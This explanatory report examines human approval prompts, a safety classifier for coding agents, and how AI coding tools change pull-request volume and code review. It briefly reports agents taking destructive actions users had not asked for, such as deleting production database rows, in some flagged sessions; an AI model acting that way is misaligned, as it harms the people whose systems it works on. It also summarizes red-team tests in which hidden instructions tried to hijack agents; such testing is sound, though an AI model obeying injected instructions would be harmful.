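Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Once in each session, the text of a normal permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed.

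Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the prompts as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of stopped commands only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but just 5% of those it wrongly allowed.

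Some of the testers do seem to have read the prompts, however. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. At that rate, the testers would have stopped about 32 of the planted commands by chance, but they stopped more than four times as many. The comparison is rough because the testers were a different group in a different setting.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. If fast clickers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later group, which would explain part of the decline. Planting several dangerous commands at random positions in each session would show whether the same person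 becomes less careful.

Developers may well do better on their own code, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have trusted the test environment to be safe. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, which gives people less reason to stay alert. It is hard to say which of these influences is strongest, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands users catch in daily work. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the classifier would probably still catch more than typical users, though perhaps not more than careful ones.

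The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053. The classifier probably didn't block everything, since it wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in the March test, but that test used different actions and possibly an older version of the classifier. Anthropic designed the study, published the results and used them to justify its new default. An independent team could repeat the test on developers' own projects and include harmless prompts in the scoring.

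Outside researchers have tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions in the material it read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09% succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves and the classifier had very little left to improve.

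### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had flagged

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

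Serious harm is probably so rare that a random sample of sessions would contain very few cases, so flagged sessions are a practical place to look. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and they can rank the two modes wrongly if the safety systems flag one mode more often. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At the published percentages, 6.3 of the flagged manual sessions and 7.2 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would look safer while causing slightly more harm. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode and check a random sample of the unflagged sessions for harm that the systems missed.

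The kind of work may also differ. Some users return to manual approval when they work on production systems, where serious harm can happen. This would give manual approval a worse record even if it prevented a lot of harm. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would make auto mode look worse because there is more time for something to go wrong. It is therefore unclear which mode the overall bias favors. The comparison gives some support to the view that auto mode is at least no worse than the prompts, but much less than a randomized trial would.

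### When Anthropic still recommends a human

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, it called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully checked every action.

Some customers who use auto mode still check certain work by hand. Kunsman at Gusto turns auto mode off when an agent works on production infrastructure and verifies each of its calls himself. Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he reads the review before it goes out.

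An engineer who switches to manual approval for one risky change will probably check it more carefully than people did in the test, where they missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The engineer knows what is at stake and has far fewer prompts to read. The testers didn't know that a dangerous command was coming, and many had already clicked through dozens of harmless prompts. But the improvement may be small, since testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

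Companies can combine human approval, the classifier and fixed limits on what an agent can do. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on an agent's files, network and commands over relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into models. Auto mode can run inside a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach if the classifier wrongly allows it. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for particular commands, such as `git push`, which sends changes to the shared repository, and leave routine commands to the classifier.

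## A company that set out to double its pull requests

Auto mode keeps the human approval before a merge, and faster agents produce more changes that need it. A study by He and colleagues followed one company from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share of its pull requests labeled "created by AI" rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

The company, which the researchers keep anonymous, sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It employs several hundred engineers, and its code combines a core that dates from 2012 with many newer services. It pays for AI coding tools and does not limit anyone's use of them. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers consider these conditions unusually favourable and treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The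 company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, not counting those that bots opened. The researchers used logs from Cursor and Claude Code to identify who used AI each month. The main comparison covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them started using AI at some point and 113 never did.

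### How much of the doubling came from AI

An active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes the months in which an engineer produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Output also rose by a factor of 2.3 among the 246 developers who were active throughout the study, so staff turnover doesn't explain the increase.

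To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues use a difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The design is "staggered", which means that it counts the months from each developer's own start with AI. The strictest version of the main model is:

log(pull requests per month) = developer + month + 0.11 × AI user + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

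The developer term stands for each person's usual output, and the month term for anything that raised or lowered everyone's output in that month. "AI user" is 1 in months when the developer used either tool and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient of 0.11 means output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI. The last term adds a gain that grows with use. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which corresponds to 1.46 times the developer's earlier output, the figure that He and colleagues use as their main estimate.

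The month term accounts for much of the rest of the increase. It can reflect better models, pressure from the target and easier approval, but also some effect of AI. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label, so the comparison group included some AI users. Counting those 36 as users makes the estimated effect larger.

The gain that grows with use is harder to interpret. Developers who open more pull requests also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output could lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The gain also may not require months of practice. Because the model uses a logarithm, a developer's first 1,000 AI-written lines account for about 0.17 of the 0.27 that this term contributes by April 2026, and an agent can write 1,000 lines in a day.

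An event study supports the basic comparison, since output was flat in the months before developers started using AI and rose only afterwards. It reached 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. These figures come from a version that controls less strictly for calendar time, so they probably include some growth that would have happened anyway.

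Other methods give very different estimates of the effect. Each estimate below is the average rise after adoption, combining the initial jump with the later growth.

| Method | Average rise in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| One before-and-after step at the date of the target | 42% |
| The same, leaving out the 113 non-users | 45% |
| A separate term for every month | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 18%, not statistically significant |
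| Borusyak imputation estimator | 14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The last two methods give the lowest estimates, even though they avoid the downward bias that comes from using early adopters as the comparison for later ones. For the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate, He and colleagues point to a steep rise in early 2026 among both users and non-users, which the method counts as a change over time rather than an effect of AI. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if something other than AI had caused much of the rise. All five estimates are positive, so the evidence that AI raised output is considerably better than the evidence on the size of the increase.

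The gain also depended on the age of the code. In the looser version of the model, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A company with mostly old code might therefore gain much less.

### Split pull requests and longer hours

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines between early 2025 and April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. In the looser version of the model, AI led to 1.8 times as many pull requests and 2.2 times as many changed lines by April 2026. If developers had met the target by splitting their work, the pull requests would have shrunk and the total amount of code would have stayed about the same.

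The increase in changed lines is good evidence that developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests, but it is weaker evidence that they did more useful work. The number of files per pull request hardly changed, so some of the extra lines may only be wordier code. When the model includes a separate term for every month, the immediate rise in changed lines is also too small to distinguish from zero.

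He and colleagues also sorted the pull requests by their titles and branch names. By April 2026, developers' use of AI was associated with 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes and 1.9 times as many for maintenance. Routine updates therefore did not drive the increase. The sorting is rough, because a third of the pull requests fitted none of the categories and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. It also cannot show whether the extra bug fixes addressed old problems or new ones.

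After adopting AI, developers were active on about 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity at unusual hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers calculate that the extra days account for at most about a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

This limit does not include longer days. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes after adoption, partly because every additional pull request leaves another time stamp. Working time could therefore explain somewhat more than a fifth of the increase, but hardly all of it. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, which at an unchanged pace would have required a working day almost twice as long.

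### Who reviewed three times as many pull requests

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, on average.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at roughly half of pull requests.

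If the total grows enough, a falling share of it can still be a larger number. The table below applies the published shares to the volume, with early 2025 set at 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
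| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times | – |

The numbers are approximate, because He and colleagues round the shares and may have measured them on a slightly different set of pull requests from the set used for total volume. Reviewers together commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but each reviewer commented on only about 1.1 times as many. Human scrutiny increased, but far more slowly than output. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

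The result depends on the starting point. The share of merged pull requests with a commented review had peaked at about 48% before the company set its target. If the share had still been that high in early 2025, commented reviews would have grown by a factor of only 1.4, and each reviewer would have written about a tenth fewer.

Silent approvals can weaken a review rule without anyone removing it. The records can still show that a colleague approved each change, even if reviewers put less and less thought into approving. The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received only a silent approval rose from about 56% in early 2025 to about 69% by April 2026. This rise fits Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, in which a reviewer under pressure does best to check less thoroughly.

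A reviewer who approves silently may still have read the pull request carefully. By the end of the study, bots were reviewing most pull requests, and they may already have raised the points a human reviewer would have made. But pull requests had also become longer, which should give reviewers more to comment on. The data do not include reading times, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the increase in silent approvals was due to carelessness.

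Automated review replaced human review on some pull requests and supplemented it on others. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests and automated tools reviewed 84%, so at least 52% had both kinds of review. Between 16% and 32% had only an automated review, and at most 16% had no review at all. Unreviewed changes are common elsewhere too, according to research by Duma and colleagues cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

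### What an automated reviewer catches

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs automated reviewers find. The study used 1,000 pull requests from public projects and 800 from one large company, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An agent reviewed each pull request without being told that it contained a bug. It succeeded if the bug was among the five problems it ranked most serious.

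The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the public projects. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the merge, so an automated reviewer can catch bugs that human reviewers miss. But it missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and a company that drops human review would let those through.

The bots at the company that He and colleagues studied probably did worse. The study ended in April 2026, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, found only 47.7% of the bugs in the public projects. The agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on the large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project.

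The test does not show whether people or bots review better overall. It includes only bugs that people eventually found, so it leaves out any that both people and bots miss, and the score doesn't count false alarms. Bots can also take up developers' time. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests there also took longer to close on average. Colleagues also learn about each other's code through human review, which the test doesn't measure.

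### Why the measured delay understates the cost

He et al. found that after the company set its target, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The supplement gives the difference for each phase.

| Phase | AI-labelled compared with other pull requests |
|---|---|
| First commit to opening | 3% shorter |
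| Opening to first human review (pickup time) | 15% longer |
| First human review to merge (review lead) | 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | 22% longer |

The whole cycle can lengthen by more than any single phase because the researchers average logarithms instead of hours.

AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The researchers conclude that the extra time comes from scarce reviewing capacity, not from additional repairs. But the comparison is with the same author's other pull requests in the same month, and a shortage of reviewers would delay those too, so the shared delay cancels out. The 20% therefore measures only how much longer AI-labelled changes take than others, perhaps because they are harder to understand or because reviewers put them off, and excludes any delay to all pull requests from having more changes to review.

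The percentages don't show which phase adds the most hours either. In the invented case from the first section, a pull request waited 20 hours for its first review and then took 5 hours to merge. The 15% increase in pickup time would add 3 hours to that case, and the 20% increase in review lead would add only 1. He and colleagues report that most of the delay occurs in the review lead, but they do not publish the average hours for each phase, so the wait for a reviewer could add more hours. Silent approvals add to the uncertainty, because the time a reviewer spends reading before approving silently counts as pickup time.

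The supplement also gives the 90th-percentile cycle time for the whole company, the time that the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceed. It rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026, so the reviewers seem to have caught up.

Waiting times did not improve for pull requests that received a human review with comments. Their 90th percentile was about 63 hours before volume rose sharply, peaked at about 114, and stayed around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests fell because fewer of them received such a review. Towards the end of the study, the company also began to let AI approve some pull requests automatically, which nearly eliminated their waiting time.

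The queueing formula from the first section shows how skipped reviews can make a gate seem to cause less delay than it does. Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day and the number arriving doubles from 4.5 to 9. The average time a pull request spends waiting and in review then rises from 0.18 day to a full day. If three of the nine skip review, the reviewer receives only six a day, and the average for those six is 0.25 day.

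The average wait across all nine pull requests is 0.17 day, counting the three that skip review as zero. Reviewing everything would have meant a wait of a full day per pull request, and the company avoided that delay by leaving three changes a day unchecked. The average is therefore slightly lower than before the volume doubled, which on its own would make review look faster. The company has exchanged the delay for the risk of unchecked changes, which waiting time doesn't measure.

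The same thing happened at the company on a larger scale. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, so if reviewers had already been spending more than half of their time on reviews, they could not have given every pull request the same attention as before. The backlog would have kept growing until developers submitted less or the company found more reviewers. The company changed how it reviewed, so nobody observed that delay. The 20% is therefore closer to a lower limit on how much full human review would have slowed the work.

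Bypassing can also bias a measurement in the opposite direction. If people mostly bypass approval for simple changes, the remaining changes are harder on average and take longer, even when the queue is no worse. That may explain some of the rise from 63 to 73 hours, and it makes the 73-hour figure a poor guide to how long the bypassed changes would have taken.

The looser review also affects the output results. He and colleagues count changes in review as part of the effect of adopting AI, so the factor of 1.46 does not measure what developers would have gained under the old level of review. If reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, some of the additional work might still have been waiting for review in April 2026.

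### What flat revert rates say about quality

As human review decreased, the company's merge rate stayed almost flat, and the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers reverted AI-labelled pull requests 6.7 percentage points less often than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The company releases every merged change automatically, so a change that broke the product would reach customers quickly and somebody would probably revert it. The fact that the revert rate did not rise is therefore good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

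The revert rate is much weaker evidence about defects that take longer to appear. Developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Coding agents make repairs easier, so developers may repair faulty changes they would once have reverted, and the revert rate can fall even as the number of faults rises.

He and colleagues looked for such repairs by checking whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. But authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects should not cause. The difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, and the result after 14 days was similar. Developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general, which would explain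 the extra bug fixes.

The check is coarse, though. A bug fix by the same author followed 45.5% of all pull requests within a week, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated. The check also misses fixes by colleagues and problems that took more than two weeks to appear.

Revert rates also depend on which tasks people give to an agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured 90-day revert rates across public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The rates ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin, another coding agent, compared with 11.5% for people. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, so an agent with a low rate may have received easier work. The low rate for AI-labelled pull requests at the company could have the same cause. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages, which misses faulty code that someone rewrote without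 saying so.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that links wider participation in code review to fewer defects after release. If that also holds at this company, the effects of thinner review may appear only after the study's last month. Even a constant revert rate would mean about three times as many reverts, because the volume tripled. The company could test quality more directly by asking experienced engineers to closely examine a random sample of changes that merged in April 2026 with a silent approval or without human review, and to compare the defects with those in a similar sample from early 2025.

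## Review time after firms adopt AI coding tools

He and colleagues found a 20% delay at a single company, but that figure excludes any slowdown that affects all pull requests equally. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard University, used data from the engineering-analytics company Jellyfish to compare whole firms, so their estimates include that kind of slowdown.

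Jellyfish describes a preliminary version of the working paper, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The review figures come from a larger version, which newspapers and technology sites reported on in autumn 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, this version covers more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. It uses 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, and records from task-tracking software.

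### Which firms the study compares

Chen and Stratton used direct measurements of AI use and activity on GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, to date when each firm began using AI. TecnoAndroid reports that they distinguished agents from assistants, which only help complete code that people mostly write. They then compared firms that adopted the tools at different times, using a difference-in-differences method.

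The adoption date applies to the whole firm, including developers who never use the tool. Suppose 40% of a firm's developers use agents, everyone was equally productive before, and the other developers' output stays the same. If the firm's pull requests then rise by 23%, the agent users' output has risen by 57.5%. The study therefore estimates how a firm changes after adopting agents, which can differ a lot from how the work of the developers using them changes.

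UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the end of the study. That left few firms that hadn't adopted them for comparison, so effects that take a year or more to appear are hard to estimate.

The firms also chose when to adopt. A firm that buys agents because it is about to build a large new product would have produced more code, and probably waited longer for code reviews, even without the agents. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review at different times. One year after their contract review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted GitHub's assistant, Copilot, than firms still waiting for theirs. The study measures hiring and employment, but the same method could be used for code review times.

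The increases in code and review time that the press reported followed the arrival of agents. An earlier analysis by the same economists, Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, covered assistants. Chen and Stratton dated adoption at 500 firms by the first business licence for Copilot or Cursor, and warned that agents such as Codex and Devin might have very different effects. Cursor also has a built-in agent, so the boundary isn't sharp, but the earlier results should not be read as results about agents.

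### More code without a clear rise in completed tasks

Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* give these results for the period after adoption.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | up 30% |
| Commits | up 20% |
| Pull requests | up 23% |
| Completed tasks and features | no statistically significant change |
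| Average time to review and merge | from 7.03 to 10.48 days, up 49% |
| Comments per pull request | up 35% |
| Share of pull requests for which a reviewer asks for changes | nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | up 14% |

In its opening summary, TechRadar says comments rose by 49%, but the body of the article gives 49% for review time and 35% for comments. The body must be right, because 10.48 days is 49% more than 7.03. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* also reports an increase of 3.45 days, the difference between the two averages.

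Completed work here means resolved Issues and Epics in task-tracking software such as Jira. An Issue is usually a single task, such as fixing a bug, and an Epic groups the tasks for a larger feature. UA.News reports that the size and complexity of the tasks didn't change either, so agents don't seem to have led teams to put more work into each task, which a flat count could hide.

The count of completed tasks can miss some progress. Developers may spend the time they save on tests or on tidying old code without opening a task for it, and a team that plans ten tasks every two weeks may go on planning ten. A modest gain may also not be statistically significant. For example, an estimated increase of 5% would not be significant if the margin of error were ten percentage points either way. A rise in completed tasks as large as the rise in code seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. *Writing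 Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that gains in coding translate only partly into released software.

Developers can also finish tasks sooner without completing more of them. In their analysis of assistants, Chen and Stratton measured productivity as the share of a worker's monthly tasks completed within ten days. If ten tasks take nine days each instead of eleven, that share rises from zero to 100%, but the developer has still completed ten tasks. This measure rose more for tasks that rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company. Such tasks made up 54% of a worker's monthly total before AI, and adoption raised their share by one percentage point. Assistants therefore seem to have brought developers slightly more coding work instead of freeing them for planning.

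A few slow pull requests can raise the average review time well above the typical one. If 90 of 100 pull requests merge after one day and the other ten after about 61 days, the average is 7 days. If the ten slow ones take 96 days instead, the average rises to about 10.5 days, even though the other 90 still take one day. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nine in ten merged pull requests took less than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, even at the peak. An average of a week or more suggests either that many of the firms in the Harvard study review much more slowly than that company, or that a few pull requests stay open for months.

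Developers have more unfinished changes to keep track of, whatever the distribution. In a stable queue, the number of open pull requests equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average days each stays open. With 23% more arriving and each staying open 49% longer, about 83% more would be open at any time. This assumes the share that eventually merges stays the same, since the reported times cover only merged pull requests.

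### Why Jellyfish reports shorter cycle times

Jellyfish has a commercial interest in these results. In a press release of 17 March, the company calls its product an "AI Impact Platform" and presents the Harvard work as joint research (Jellyfish, 2026). It has also announced a research partnership with OpenAI, which sells a coding agent.

It isn't obvious which result would suit Jellyfish best. Finding that AI greatly increases output would please the firms that make coding tools, while finding that output stays flat would give customers a reason to buy better measurements. Jellyfish used the preliminary version to argue that managers who track only the number and speed of pull requests may get an incomplete view. The sample is a clearer problem than any influence on the conclusions, because companies that use software to measure their engineers may well have stricter review procedures than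 a small start-up.

Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports that pull requests increased and cycle times fell at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Cycle times can fall despite the longer review times if they include the writing of the code. For example, if agents cut the time from first commit to pull request from 10 days to 5 while review grew from 7 days to 10.5, the whole cycle would shrink from 17 days to 15.5.

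Jellyfish also describes a trend over only 13 weeks, when nearly all the firms probably already had agents, so it has no clear period before adoption. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after adoption over several years. Cycle times could have fallen that winter because the tools improved or teams had adapted to the extra work, but still have been longer than they would have been without agents. Chen and Stratton's comparison is therefore better evidence of how adoption affects review time.

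### Overloaded reviewers or more corrections

Reviews could take longer because reviewers have too much to do, or because AI-written changes need more correction. In the first case, sound changes wait for approval, which delays work without improving it. In the second, part of the delay is time spent repairing faults that would otherwise have reached the shared code, where somebody would have had to repair them later or live with them.

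Pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8%, and lines of code per reviewer by about 14%. The total number of pull requests rose 23%, and the share of employees doing reviews rose 14%. Infobae reports no significant change in total employment, so the number of reviewers also rose by about 14%. Some reviewers' workloads may have grown by more than the average, because new reviewers may take only a few easy changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

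Even an 8% rise in pull requests can matter if reviewers have little time to spare. By the simple queueing formula from the first section, a reviewer who can handle 10 pull requests a day and receives 8.06 keeps each for about half a day on average. If 8.7 arrive, that time rises by 49%. For a reviewer who starts with 5 a day, the same 8% rise would add only about 9%. Overload could therefore account for all of the percentage increase in review time or very little of it, depending on how busy the reviewers already were. But the formula gives times of less than a day, while the firms' averages are a week or more. Most of that week must come from something the formula leaves out, such as authors who take days to respond or changes nobody is in a hurry to merge.

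The rise in requests for changes is the best evidence for the explanation that AI-generated code needs more correction. Reviewers at these firms sent back a larger share of pull requests, although Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model implies that reviewers under pressure might ask for fewer changes. Longer pull requests probably don't explain the rise, because lines of code grew by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, or only about 6% more lines per pull request. According to TechRadar, Chen and Stratton also argue that AI-generated code needs substantially more corrections.

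The 35% rise in comments is weaker evidence, because some of the comments may come from bots. UA.News reports that AI agents left 23.3% of all review comments as of March 2026. If the 35% includes bot comments and there were almost none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request. If it covers only human comments, people wrote 35% more.

More requests for changes don't prove that the code got worse. Reviewers may trust AI-written code less and object to things they would have accepted from a colleague. Authors may also check an agent's work less carefully before opening a pull request, leaving reviewers to find some faults that authors used to fix before review.

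Corrections alone would also have to take a long time to explain the extra 3.45 days. If reviewers used to request changes on 10% of pull requests and now do so on 20%, each additional request would have to add 34.5 days. If the share went from 30% to 60%, each would have to add 11.5 days. The second case is easier to believe, but 11.5 days is still a long time for a repair that an agent could often make in an hour. Waiting probably accounts for a good part of the increase, unless reviewers were already sending back a large share of pull requests before agents arrived.

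Correcting code can add another wait for review. For example, a change might wait two days for a reviewer, who finds a fault. The author repairs it in one day, then waits two more days for a second review. Only one of the five days was spent on the repair. The second wait happened because the code was faulty, but it lasted two days because the reviewer was busy. Faulty code can also delay sound code by taking up reviewing time that other people's changes need.

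To separate the two causes, Chen and Stratton could measure how long each pull request waited for a reviewer and how long it waited for its author. They could also look at human-written pull requests at firms that adopted agents. If those also slowed down, without more requests for changes, reviewers were probably overloaded.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) offers some outside support for the correction explanation. It finds that agents' code introduces more defects, and that it causes the largest maintenance burden in projects that merge it without review. Those projects may be careless in other ways too, so the missing review may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a good reason not to count all of the extra 3.45 days as a loss.

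The best remedy depends on the cause of the delay. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, Chen and Stratton recommend investing in review capacity. This would shorten the wait for sound and faulty changes alike, but it would not reduce the number of faults. Firms could do that by having agents run better tests before they open a pull request. Infobae reports that the economists expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves, but that their data don't yet show this happening.

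Automated review doesn't seem to have relieved people of the extra volume so far. In a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for review, most of them at least half the time. People who used it, or used it more often, were no less likely to struggle with the volume of reviews. Interviews suggested that people may turn to AI because they already have too much to review, which could hide a benefit. In the Harvard sample, 80% of firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but people wrote more than three quarters of the review comments.

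## How much extra code becomes released software

Chen and Stratton found that firms wrote more code after adopting agents but did not clearly complete more tasks. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers' work further, through to the release of new versions. They studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot and when.

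The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, the only thing Copilot offered in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run commands while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs on remote computers, take a task and return a pull request.

Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Demirer and colleagues state on their paper's title page that at least one of the three has disclosed additional relationships that may be relevant to the research, but they do not describe those relationships there. Their main finding, that most of the gain in coding fades before release, does little to promote Copilot. They circulated the working paper before peer review.

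### From lines of code to releases

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted any of them. The matched developer was active on GitHub at the same time the year before, with a similar number of commits in the preceding eleven weeks. Agents were not yet widely available then, so this avoids comparing adopters with people whose agent use went undetected. The researchers then divided each developer's weekly output by that person's average before adoption and compared the changes within each pair.

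They ran the same comparison for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on different computers. The Docker column roughly indicates how much of the rise could come from developers adopting a tool just as they start to work harder. All figures are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
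| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +12% |

Press accounts of the study give two figures for the rise in releases. Quartz reports 20%, while Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gives 30%. Both figures appear in the study's 27 May 2026 version. The 20% is the effect of interactive agents alone, and the 30% includes another 10% from autocomplete. Autonomous agents add nothing to the total because they cannot publish a release themselves, and Demirer and colleagues could not separate out their indirect contribution. The 20% therefore corresponds to the 741% rise in lines of code, and the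 30% to the 180% rise in commits for all three generations together.

The 30% figure is the rougher of the two. It adds results from different developers in different years, and many people who adopted agents in 2025 probably already used autocomplete. If so, the two effects should be multiplied, which gives 33%.

Even the 20% is uncertain. Releases rose by 12% after developers adopted Docker, and chance could explain the difference between the two figures. Docker may well help people release software, so subtracting the whole 12% would be an overcorrection. The results also differ widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code and by 38% among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, counting only the work they did outside its pull requests. They rose by only 0.2% among adopters of Codex, although those developers opened 62% more pull requests of their own.

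### What the percentages leave out

The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so it does not mean that these developers together produced eight times as much code. Someone who wrote very little before adoption can have a large influence on the average. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 105%, but their combined output grows by only 12%.

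One version of the analysis splits developers into ten groups by their earlier output. The number of lines of code changed rose by more than 13,000% in the lowest group and fell by 3% in the highest. Pull requests rose by 262% among developers who had opened the fewest before and by 9% among those who had opened the most. The large gap between code and releases is therefore found mainly among people who had not been writing much code on GitHub.

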